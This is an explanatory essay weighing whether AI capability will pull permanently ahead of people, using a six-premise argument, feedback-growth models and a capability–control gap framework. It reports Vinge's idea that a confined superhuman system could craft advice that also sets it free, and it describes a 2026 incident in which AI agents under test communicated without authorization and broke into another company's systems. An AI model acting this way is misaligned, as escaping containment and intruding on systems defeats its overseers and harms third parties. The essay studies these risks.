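# Whether a widening capability gap between humans and AI could leave people permanently unable to catch up

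## The claim, its origins and the argument behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems match or beat human experts on a growing number of tests, and new systems usually do better than the ones they replace. Some writers conclude that AI will overtake people in nearly every kind of thinking, keep improving, and leave humanity permanently in a lesser position. Mathematicians voiced parts of this idea as early as the 1950s. By September 2026 it had reached the United States Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban the most advanced form of AI, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

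The online magazine Fair Observer published the full claim in an April 2026 opinion piece. The author argues that once AI passes human intelligence and starts to improve itself, a gigantic gap will open, because human intelligence "will remain static at the point where it was surpassed" while AI advances exponentially. The author compares this to the fable of the chessboard on which each square holds twice as many grains of wheat as the one before. People absorb the first few doublings easily, but the later ones dwarf all the earlier ones. Borrowing a comparison from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the author predicts that humans will be to AI what chickens are now to humans, and calls humanity's loss of its central place irreversible.

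Others who share the worry emphasize different dangers. Max Tegmark, who researches AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is concerned about losing control of the machines, and told CBS News that "we're getting so close to being outsmarted". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, fears that even if developers kept control, they would hold more concentrated power than anyone in history. For some, the main danger is extinction. Asked in January 2026 how societies could become more resilient to AI, a researcher from the AI institute Mila replied in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) that the question seemed to presume humans would still exist. The claim about a capability gap, by contrast, concerns people who survive but cannot regain their place.

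### From Turing to Vinge

The British mathematician Alan Turing outlined the argument in 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes him as expecting machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" soon after they began to think, and at some stage to take control.

The British statistician I. J. Good described how such a gap could arise in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good inferred that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need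 ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

In his opening sentence, Good states that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He evidently thought that people could fall far behind in intelligence and still be better off in every other way, as long as his condition about docility held. In the passage that later writers quote as a warning about being left behind, he does not argue that people would lose anything except their intellectual lead.

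Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that "the human era" would end shortly afterwards. He called the event the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the future stop working, and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He stood by those dates in *The Technological Singularity* (2010).

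Vinge's argument starts from speed. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the world. Humans can test possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such tests faster still would open a gap between themselves and humans like the one between humans and other animals. He thought Good had described the runaway growth in machine intelligence but missed its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits.

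Vinge also doubted that people could keep control of a superhuman system by confining it. If it thought a million times faster than they did, it would have years of its own time to devise helpful advice that would also set it free. He did not expect laws to stop the development of such systems either, because each advance in automation gives such an advantage that if one group banned it, another would make it instead. He predicted unemployment as a sign that such systems were approaching, with truly productive work falling to an ever smaller elite.

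Vinge thought human intelligence could be increased, whereas the Fair Observer piece treats it as fixed. His routes to the Singularity included close links between people and computers and biological improvement of the brain, and he thought it very likely that amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building an intelligent machine from scratch. In the best future he could imagine, humans became their own successors, and only those who chose to stay unaltered fell behind. The thesis that AI advances while human intelligence stays fixed is therefore narrower than his.

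### The basic terms

A *superintelligence* is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every cognitive domain. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building one, similarly defines it in a petition quoted by CBS News as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

An *intelligence explosion* is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The philosopher David Chalmers, who credits the basic argument to Good, describes each generation of machines creating a more intelligent one. An explosion would quickly widen the gap between humans and AI, but steady progress by human engineers could also widen it.

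The *capability gap* is the difference between what AI systems and unaided people can do on a stated set of tasks, by a stated measure. The tasks and the measure must both be stated because changing either can change which side is ahead.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced a widely used measure of AI capability called the *time horizon*. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and the time they take sets each task's length. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. A ten-hour horizon therefore refers to work that would take a skilled person ten hours, however long the AI system takes.

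A 50% success rate is a low standard for most work, and a simple model shows how much the horizon shrinks at higher ones. Suppose a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any point in a task. If *h* is its 50% horizon, its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is 0.5 raised to the power *t/h*. With a ten-hour horizon, the system reaches 80% success only on tasks of about three hours, and 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), citing the philosopher Toby Ord's analysis of METR's data, puts the 80% horizon at roughly a quarter of the 50% one, a little shorter than this formula gives.

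### Where AI stands against people in late 2026

AI is ahead on many bounded tasks, which are clearly stated and have answers that can be graded. On a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, specialists with doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Within about a year, models had passed the specialists. In 2025 a Google DeepMind system reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42 on new problems within the time limit for human contestants. Margondai and colleagues find that where AI overtakes experts, it has repeatedly gone from well below them to level or better in one to two years. They also discount many of the headline scores because some models' training data included test material and developers often grade their own systems.

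*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that AI systems score at or above human baselines on particular types of task but are not stable or reliable enough on complex real-world ones. According to *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), current systems often struggle to maintain lasting memory, keep to long-term goals and adapt over time.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) offers an explanation that fits the constant-risk model above. People do not face the same risk of failure every hour, at least until they get bored or tired, because they learn during a task, have sudden insights, and come back from breaks with better ideas. A coding agent may instead persist with a bad strategy. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison from Stanford's 2025 AI Index in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both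 had two hours for a research-engineering task, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Those agents are now old, and newer ones complete much longer tasks, so in late 2026 AI's long-run reliability is better described as unproven than as plainly inferior.

Two other human advantages seem more secure, learning language from less data and doing physical tasks. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, whereas developers train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 AI Index. Margondai and colleagues add that the human advantage has been shrinking on one test after another.

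Experts interpret this mixed record differently. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans, which seems to conflict with Tegmark's "so close". The disagreement is partly about how to measure AI's abilities. Tegmark's view has more support if AI is judged by the examinations it has passed than if it is judged by everything a competent adult does in a month.

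### The argument in six premises

None of the writers above sets out every step between a gap in ability and a permanent loss. Written out, the argument has six premises:

1. AI exceeds people on most tasks that matter.
2. The capability gap keeps growing.
3. People cannot raise their own abilities fast enough to close it.
4. Help from AI does not let people keep pace.
5. People who cannot keep pace lose income, influence or control.
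6. The loss cannot be undone.

From these it follows that AI will leave people behind for good.

The words "that matter" are important to premise 1 because they limit it to tasks on which income, influence or control depends. Chess programs have outplayed every human for many years without harming anyone's standing outside the chess world. But AI need not surpass people at every task. NDTV's *OpenAI Scientist Warns Of Risks As AI Systems Become More Powerful* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI becomes highly useful or dangerous once it surpasses people in enough important areas. The argument can therefore apply before superintelligence arrives.

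If AI's lead stayed the same size, people would have a fixed target. They could study the systems, learn from them, and perhaps match them after a generation or two of better schooling. Under premise 2, the lead grows, so the target keeps moving. The premise also requires a measure on which AI is already ahead. Margondai and colleagues decline to assert that the gap is widening because, as they wrote in July 2026, AI was still behind professionals on the time-horizon measure, though it was catching up.

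AI would not pull ahead of people whose abilities were growing just as fast. Premise 3 rules out such human growth, so it has to cover every means of improving the human mind, from education and drugs to genetic selection and brain implants. The Fair Observer article takes the premise for granted by calling human intelligence static. The premise's weaker wording, "fast enough", allows for real human improvement, so the argument depends on how the two rates of growth compare.

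Premise 4 is that, even with AI's help, people who have given up on matching AI could not follow what it does well enough and soon enough to understand, check and decide on it. A health minister without medical training already handles a similar task with the help of expert advice. Similarly, AI could supply advice, explanations and some of the checking. In mathematics, a small program can already confirm a machine-written proof that no person has read. The economics blogger Noah Smith gives an economic reason to believe the premise in Noahpinion's *You are no longer the smartest type*. Engineers still check the software that AI agents write, but he expects the checking to become uneconomical as the agents improve.

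Premise 5 moves the argument from ability to what people stand to lose. It needs a mechanism to explain why less capable people would lose income or power, because pensioners, shareholders and voters have one or the other without being the most capable people. Employers might stop paying for human work, as Vinge expected. AI systems might escape human control, as Tegmark fears. Or the few people who control those systems might no longer need anyone else, as Kokotajlo worries. A reader can accept one of these mechanisms and reject the other two.

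Premise 6 is the first in the list to support the claim that the gap would be permanent. Workers and whole countries have fallen behind before and caught up. For the gap to be permanent, every remedy people still have after falling behind must fail, including political action and a decision to stop using the AI systems. "Permanent" can mean anything from "for a working lifetime" to "for ever", and the premise is easier to defend if the word means a shorter period.

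The argument depends on all six premises. It fails if AI's lead stops growing, if people find a way to keep pace, or if the loss turns out to be reversible. Someone who gave each premise a 90% chance and treated the six as independent would have to give all six together about a 53% chance; at 80% each, the figure is 26%. But the premises are not independent, because an intelligence explosion would widen the gap, outpace human enhancement and overwhelm human checking all at once. Someone who expects one can therefore reasonably give all six together a much higher chance.

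If one of its premises is false, this particular argument fails, but that would not make people safe. Pachocki points out that AI systems are increasingly capable of breaking into computer systems, which lets them affect important infrastructure. People could lose control to machines with that skill even if the machines remained worse than them at most other things.

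## Catching up, keeping pace and being left behind

People can fall far behind others in ability without losing anything. Everyone relies on people who are better at medicine, law or boiler repair, and most are not harmed by it. "Falling behind" covers several conditions that need separate names.

*Catching up* means matching AI again on the tasks in question. *Keeping pace* means following what AI does well enough and soon enough to understand it, check it and make decisions about it, without matching its ability. *Being left behind* means losing income, influence or control because other people or machines are more capable. Premise 3 of the argument is that people cannot catch up, premise 4 is that they cannot keep pace, and premise 5 is that people who cannot keep pace will be left behind.

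Any of these can happen without the others. A conductor who plays the violin badly can still hear that a violinist is flat and ask for the passage again, so she keeps pace without catching up. An editor may write as well as any of her contributors and still be unable to read everything they send her. Political Theology's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* quotes the philosopher Günther Anders on this problem of volume. He observed in 1980 that a computer can produce more data in a second than a thousand people could use in a thousand hours.

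Catching up does not necessarily undo the losses from having fallen behind. A shop that loses its customers to a better rival may improve until it is just as good and still not win them back, because they have settled in elsewhere. People who fell behind AI and later matched it could likewise fail to regain what they had lost.

### What protects the weaker party

Nobody multiplies eight-digit numbers as fast as a pocket calculator. People still keep pace with it because they can check its answers, by estimating or by dividing to undo the multiplication, and they decide which sums are worth doing. Most people gained from the machine. But offices once employed clerks, whose job title was "computer", to do sums all day. Those clerks could check every answer too, but they still lost their work because the machine did the sums more cheaply and they had no other service to sell.

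Chess players lost to engines long ago but have kept their titles, prize money and audiences, because tournament rules exclude engines and spectators want to watch people play. Few occupations have such protection. In engineering, for example, hardly anyone would pay more to cross a bridge because a person had calculated the stresses by hand.

A patient under anaesthetic cannot match the surgeon's skill or follow the operation, but she has other protections. She can refuse consent or ask for a second opinion beforehand, and afterwards she can tell whether the pain has gone and sue if something went wrong. The surgeon also wants the operation to succeed, if only to protect her own reputation. Much of the patient's safety depends on other surgeons, who can judge the work when she cannot.

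Shareholders rarely know a large company's business as well as its managers do, but they own the profits and can vote out the board. Auditors and courts make it harder for managers to take the money for themselves, though some still do. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a similar arrangement between people and AI. They argue that people can delegate a great deal and keep meaningful agency without supervising every action or understanding every component, as long as they can still shape the aims, challenge decisions and change the arrangement. They also warn that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence. Shareholders are already close to that position if they can vote only for candidates the managers chose, and the power to dismiss managers is of little use if those managers can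 refuse to leave.

An ageing parent may fall behind a grown child in memory, strength and earning power, and will probably never catch up. She usually keeps her home, her pension and a say in family decisions. The home and the pension are legally hers, but once she can no longer manage them she depends mainly on the child's affection. Some children abuse that trust. People who hope that AI systems will look after humans because they care about them are hoping for a similar relationship. However, the parent had many years to bring the child up, and the child is human too.

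Animals have weaker protection. Smith, the blogger who expects people to stop checking AI-written software because of the cost, begins the same essay with his pet rabbit accidentally biting his finger. He put a plaster on it, but a tiger would have killed him. He thinks this is why most people keep pets that are weaker than they are and can be restrained if necessary. With AI, he writes, "we'll all be sleeping next to a tiger."

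The rabbit has food and shelter because Smith is fond of it, and it cannot make him keep providing them. It owns nothing, cannot sue and cannot choose another owner.

Smith compares living with AI to sleeping next to a tiger. Tigers are much stronger than people, but people can put them in zoos because people are more intelligent, and Smith thinks people will not have that advantage over AI. His comparison leaves out that AI systems run on computers that people own and supply with electricity, whereas a tiger doesn't depend on the person sleeping next to it. This gives people an advantage only as long as they are able and willing to switch the computers off.

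In the cases of the patient, the shareholders and the parent, somebody about as capable as the stronger party can act for the weaker one. Another surgeon can understand what the surgeon did, and an auditor can understand what the managers did. If AI were the stronger party, the enforcers would be either people, who might not be able to understand what it did, or other AI systems, which would also need somebody to check them. These cases show that the less capable party need not lose out, but the same protections might fail against an AI more capable than all of the enforcers.

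One reply is that enforcers can make up for a gap in ability with numbers and resources. A government can restrain a brilliant criminal because it has thousands of police officers and he is one person. But an AI system can run thousands of copies at once, so the reply works only if people control the computers on which the copies would run.

### When a gap is widening

Premise 2 is that the capability gap keeps growing, and whether it does can depend on arithmetic. Suppose people score 10 on some scale of ability and never improve, while AI goes from 20 to 40 to 60.

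| | Start | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| AI | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Difference | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Ratio | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Growth of the ratio since the previous score | – | 100% | 50% |

The difference grows by 20 each time. The ratio also rises by equal steps, but its percentage growth slows. It doubles, then grows by half, and would grow by a third if AI went on to 80. An observer could therefore truthfully report either that AI is pulling away steadily or that it is pulling away ever more slowly.

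If people improve as well, the difference between AI and human capability can grow while the ratio shrinks. For example, if people go from 10 to 30 while AI goes from 20 to 50, the difference doubles from 10 to 20, but the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.7. We then can't say whether the gap has widened without a reason to prefer one measure.

A threshold often matters more than either the difference or the ratio. Suppose that people who score 10 can reliably check the work of any system that scores up to 30. They lose that ability once AI passes 30, and they have none of it left to lose if AI then rises to 60 or 600. In other cases, AI never reaches such a threshold. The small program that checks machine-written proofs works however capable the system that wrote them is, so the person who runs it does not fall further behind as that system improves.

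In chess, the wider a rating gap already is, the less a further increase lowers the weaker player's expected score. Under the standard rating formula, a player can expect to score 50 points in 100 games against an equal. She can expect about 9 against an opponent rated 400 points higher, about 1 if the difference is 800, and about a tenth of a point if it is 1,200.

Continued growth therefore matters a great deal to whether people can catch up with AI, but much less to whether they can check its work once they have crossed the threshold for doing so or found a method that has no threshold.

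### The capability–control gap

A comparison between AI and human ability also leaves out most of what people use to control machines. Sienicki and Sienicki propose a different comparison, which they call the capability–control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for the consequential things AI systems can do at time *t* in a particular setting, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments, other institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems.

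C_control depends only partly on human intelligence. An engineer who gives an AI system read-only access to a database improves control without making anyone more intelligent. AI could therefore move further ahead of people in ability while the capability–control gap shrinks. The reverse is also possible, because a fairly limited system can be hard to control if its operators connect it to important decisions or run it on a large enough scale.

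Sienicki and Sienicki are careful not to claim too much for the formula, which looks more precise than it is. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, and scoring both from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. As in the example of 20, 40 and 60, the choice of scale would change both the size of the gap and how fast it seemed to grow. They add that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have started with a safety margin and may still have some of it left. A gap that stays the same may have been unsafe from the beginning.

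Control becomes inadequate when the gap reaches a hypothetical limit, which is not given a number. Suppose the gap is now 10 and the limit is 30. If the gap widens by 2 a year, it reaches the limit in ten years. If it widens by 8 in the first year and by half as much each year after that, it never exceeds 26 and control never fails. A gap that widens at a steady rate will eventually reach any fixed limit, so the caution about widening gaps is right about any given moment but offers lasting reassurance only to someone who expects the growth to slow down or the limit to rise.

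Sienicki and Sienicki also list what a human reviewer needs for oversight to be real: usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. By this standard, keeping pace with a system requires more than understanding it. Even a reviewer who understands it perfectly has not kept pace if she hears of its decisions a week late or has no power to stop it.

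### Anders and the Promethean gap

In *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956), the philosopher Anders described another kind of gap, between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for. He called it the "Promethean gap", after the Titan who gave fire to humanity. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, explains that the hydrogen bomb was Anders's main example. People could build it but could not adequately imagine its consequences, and they could kill hundreds of thousands without being able to mourn them.

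Anders's gap lies within the same people, between what they create and what they can picture. It doesn't require a machine to be more capable than its makers, since a hydrogen bomb has no intelligence. The gap is closer to a failure to keep pace, and it can remain even when people are able to check an AI system's work. A person might check every step and find no mistake, yet have no real idea of what the work will do to the people it affects. Anders did not think this failing was beyond remedy. Schraube, in *Torturing Things*, reports that he looked to "moral imagination" to reconnect what people create with their ability to picture it.

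An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and security publication, applies the idea to a 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unauthorized communication between the agents had been visible inside OpenAI since May, but its significance became clear only after a security alert in July led to a wider investigation. OpenAI had the evidence but did not understand it soon enough, which is a failure to keep pace even though no superintelligence was involved.

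Anders believed that the Promethean gap affected everyone, whatever their rank. Dawsey, writing for socialist readers, objects that treating the gap as universal leaves out the conflict between workers and the owners of capital. This is a good objection when it comes to being left behind, because a company's owners and employees may understand its AI systems equally badly, while the owners grow rich from them and the employees lose their jobs.

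Anders also wrote about a feeling he called Promethean shame. In *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, Pollman retells the story Anders used to introduce it, which comes from his 1942 diary. At a technology exhibition in California, Anders's companion lowered his eyes when a complicated machine started up and hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed to bring such clumsy instruments near it. The man had lost no income or influence, but he was judging his hands by what the machine did well.

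### Vallor's objection to "superhuman"

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, thinks people who call AI "superhuman" make a similar mistake about the mind. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she recounts asking the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at a conference how a system with no conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster.

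Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor answers with the example of Colossus, a British computer that broke codes faster than people could during the Second World War. Colossus would count as superhuman if beating people at one task were enough. Bengio's definition excludes it by requiring many tasks, but in Vallor's view adding tasks helps only if a human being is nothing more than a versatile machine for completing them. She similarly objects that OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, reduces human intelligence to what the market will pay for.

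Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, concedes that AI still lacks fundamental pieces but points to how quickly its competence has grown, and thinks the missing pieces could take a few years or many decades. Vallor could accept this point about timing without changing her mind about the word. Smith answers her more directly, arguing that "intelligence is as intelligence does." He grants that AI may never think as people do and that intelligence has no single indisputable measure, but notes that a submarine goes faster than any fish even though it has no fins to paddle.

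On the narrow question of who might be left behind, Smith has the stronger argument. An employer can replace a brave and compassionate worker with a system that is neither, and a system can break into a power station without having an inner life. Vallor does not deny such dangers, and she agrees that AI needs much better governance. She objects to the word "superhuman" and the picture of humanity behind it. Her objection still bears on what people should count as a loss. Someone who values friendship, courage or play for its own sake keeps it when a machine scores higher on a test, and has no reason to feel ashamed.

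### Three senses of "permanent"

People who call a loss permanent may mean that nobody will ever reverse it, that the losers cannot reverse it on their own, or that nothing could reverse it.

A loss can last forever because nobody bothers to reverse it. Many adults who gave up long division when they bought a calculator will never do it again, though a weekend's practice would bring the skill back. Other losses can be reversed only with someone else's help, as when a patient with a burst appendix needs a surgeon. People who had lost control over AI might likewise get it back if the systems, or the few people in charge of them, chose to return it. Some losses cannot be reversed by anyone, such as the burning of a manuscript's only copy.

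Premise 6 covers only the means people still have after the loss, so it can hold even if rescue is possible. If people could regain their position only through a gift they had no way of bringing about, they would be like Smith's rabbit, and premise 6 would hold.

Evidence that a loss is permanent is hard to find, because observations up to any date can show only that people have not recovered yet. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that neither a failure to recover by a given date nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves a loss irreversible. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why each realistic way of recovering would remain unavailable.

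Whether a gap is permanent is also a separate question from whether it causes a permanent loss. The ageing parent never regains her lead over her child, but she may lose nothing she cares about. A temporary gap, on the other hand, could cause a permanent loss. If one government used a ten-year lead in AI to take control of every army and court, the rest of the world might match its technology in the eleventh year and still have no way to regain control of them.

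## Whether AI capability will keep pulling away

Premise 2 is that AI's lead over people will keep growing, though a gap can last without widening. Ordinary engineering could widen the gap for years. Those who expect it to widen faster and faster usually rely on feedback. AI systems can do AI research, so each improvement should help bring about the next.

### Chalmers's version of the feedback argument

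Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into an argument with numbered premises. In his notation, AI is at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
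3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to each premise to allow for disasters, a lack of interest in building such systems, and deliberate efforts to prevent them.

He supports the first premise partly by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers have foresight, so they should manage it much faster. The second premise depends on whether people can improve the method they use to build the first human-level system. Parents produce human-level intelligence by having children but have no easy way to improve that method, whereas engineers can nearly always improve a program or a training method.

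The third premise introduces feedback. It rests on Good's reasoning that a machine more intelligent than its designers could design a better machine than they can. That machine could then design a better one still. If every machine exceeds its designer by at least the same amount, the series eventually reaches AI++.

The steps could also get shorter. If the machines' speed doubles after every two years of their own working time, the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would stop the doubling before then, but he doubts that human brains are close to those limits.

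The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks the most promising way to attack the argument is to deny this thesis. For example, a 10% gain in intelligence might allow only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines would keep improving forever, but their total gain would stay below 22%.

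The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the technology think tank IEET, complained that Chalmers refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's paper does define them, but it assumes a single measure of intelligence, which he admits may not exist. He therefore offers a version of his argument that instead needs some ability, such as programming, that helps a system build successors with more of that ability. Other abilities will grow along with programming only if they are correlated with it, so AI could become very good at improving AI without pulling away from people at, say, politics or nursing.

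### What the strength of the feedback decides

A simple model shows how much depends on the proportionality thesis. Let *A* be AI capability on some scale, and let dA/dt be the speed at which it rises:

dA/dt = cA^p

The constant *c* sets the general pace. The exponent *p* is the strength of the feedback, so when capability rises by 1%, the speed of improvement rises by about *p*%. It measures the net effect of better systems speeding up research and easy ideas running out. At *p* = 0 the two effects cancel, and capability rises by the same amount every year. At *p* = 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast.

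Dividing both sides by *A* gives the relative growth rate, cA^(p−1). If *p* is below 1, this rate falls as capability rises. If *p* equals 1, it stays constant and capability grows exponentially. If *p* is above 1, the rate keeps rising, and capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Chalmers's machines, whose speed doubles after a fixed amount of their own working time, correspond to *p* = 2.

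The table starts capability at 1, growing at a rate of 10% a year.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 50 | 12 | 148 | – |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the last column means only that some limit outside the model would have to constrain growth within ten years. In the first row, the figures for *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 1 after five years differ by about 6%, which is less than the error in most measures of AI capability. A short record is therefore weak evidence of which kind of growth is under way.

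Capability also rises without limit in the column for *p* = 0.5. If human capability stays fixed, AI's lead therefore keeps growing even when the feedback is weak. Premise 2 doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, although an explosion would leave people much less time to respond.

The value of *p* also depends on the scale. A quantity that doubles every year has *p* = 1, but its logarithm rises by equal steps and has *p* = 0. Chalmers similarly says that if his own argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure.

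### Diminishing returns

Research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed many more researchers just to keep progressing at the same rate. Critics including the philosopher David Thorstad doubt an intelligence explosion for this reason. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equivalent of *p* in traditional industries is well below 1.

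But unlike a better strain of wheat, a better AI system can do AI research. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's present computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. To slow progress, diminishing returns would then have to outweigh the effect of this larger workforce.

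Economists call the returns to research effort *r*. If AI did all AI research, progress would speed up when *r* was above 1 and slow down when it was below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. They warn that the data are limited and the models simplified. The estimates come from a period when people did most of the research, and they might not hold after a hundredfold increase in effort.

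AI may also have contributed mainly to the easier parts of AI research so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest, and notes that several researchers think today's agents pick only the low-hanging fruit. A METR experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, tested agents on a task with few easy gains left, taken from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and each further 1% took roughly 16 hours of work. Six AI models, each working alone from an already highly optimised version, added little. The starting version dates from March 2026, so newer systems may do better, but the feedback argument depends on AI making progress after the easy gains are gone, which is what the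 experiment tested.

### Intelligence as the work of whole societies

The AI researcher François Chollet made a different objection in 2017, which Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) quotes and criticises. Chollet argued that most of what people call intelligence comes from civilisation's tools, language and accumulated knowledge, and only a small part from the individual brain. In his view, a person with a very high IQ does not usually achieve far more than other able people, because circumstances matter too. He said that no individual had ever designed anything more intelligent than himself, and he expected the same of a superhuman AI. He concluded that intelligence would keep expanding at a roughly linear pace, as he thought it always had.

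Morning Coffee replies that AI developers already work as a group and have built systems that beat each of them at many tasks. AI systems can form groups too, so if a society of millions of researchers is more intelligent than any of its members, a society of millions of AI systems could be as well. This is a good answer to the claim about individual designers, but it doesn't show that AI societies would improve quickly, since human science has had millions of researchers for decades without an intelligence explosion.

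Even if Chollet is right about linear progress, AI's lead over people would keep growing. Linear growth is the case of *p* = 0, as when AI's score went from 20 to 40 to 60 in the earlier example while people stayed at 10. His view does challenge the comparison with *unaided* people. If intelligence belongs to a civilisation and its tools, people who can use AI share in its gains. That is a reason to doubt premise 4, the claim that AI's help will not let people keep pace.

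Chollet also thought that the surrounding economy and culture put a hard limit on how useful any software can be. A drug that a program designs in a minute still has to go through clinical trials. Morning Coffee answers that this concerns AI's usefulness, not whether AI can improve itself. But premise 1 covers only tasks on which income, influence or control depends, so usefulness is a large part of the question.

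### Computers, experiments and waiting

Even if AI systems did all the thinking in AI research, and kept getting cleverer, they would still need computers to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how strong such a limit can be. If experiments take up a tenth of the time a project needs, making everything else instantaneous speeds the project up only tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues give a related example in which the cost of training is the sum of two parts. If the parts cost the same and AI makes one of them almost free, training becomes nearly twice as efficient, but the improvement then stalls unless AI also starts improving the other part. They call such a temporary burst a growth spurt.

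It is uncertain whether the need to run experiments would hold AI back. Chan and colleagues find that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce explosive progress. If small experiments reliably show what will work in large systems, the need for experiments limits progress much less. Training runs, which can take three months or more, also cause delays, though developers can keep improving an already finished model in the meantime.

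Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided the problem by having models make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. In biology, checking whether an attempt succeeded can require slow laboratory work.

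Money can relieve some of these shortages. More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data. This feedback is slower than the software kind because companies must build factories and data centres. A shortage of computers could therefore prevent an explosion, but AI would still improve, and extend its lead, at a rate set by the supply of chips.

### Tasks with a ceiling

A ceiling on performance is different, because it stops the gap from growing altogether. If *K* is the best possible performance, the model becomes:

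dA/dt = cA^p(1 − A/K)

As *A* approaches *K*, the last factor approaches zero and improvement stops, however large *p* is. No person or AI system will ever be able to call a fair coin correctly more than half the time on average. In noughts and crosses, the ceiling is never losing, and even a child can learn to play that well, so people reach the ceiling too and the gap disappears.

Some parts of AI research have ceilings of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If a kernel is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. Improvements in other algorithms have multiplied efficiency many times over and may keep doing so.

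Once an AI system answers every question on a test correctly, its score cannot rise any further, but a harder test might show that it is still improving. The system can also become faster and cheaper to use, which may matter more to an employer.

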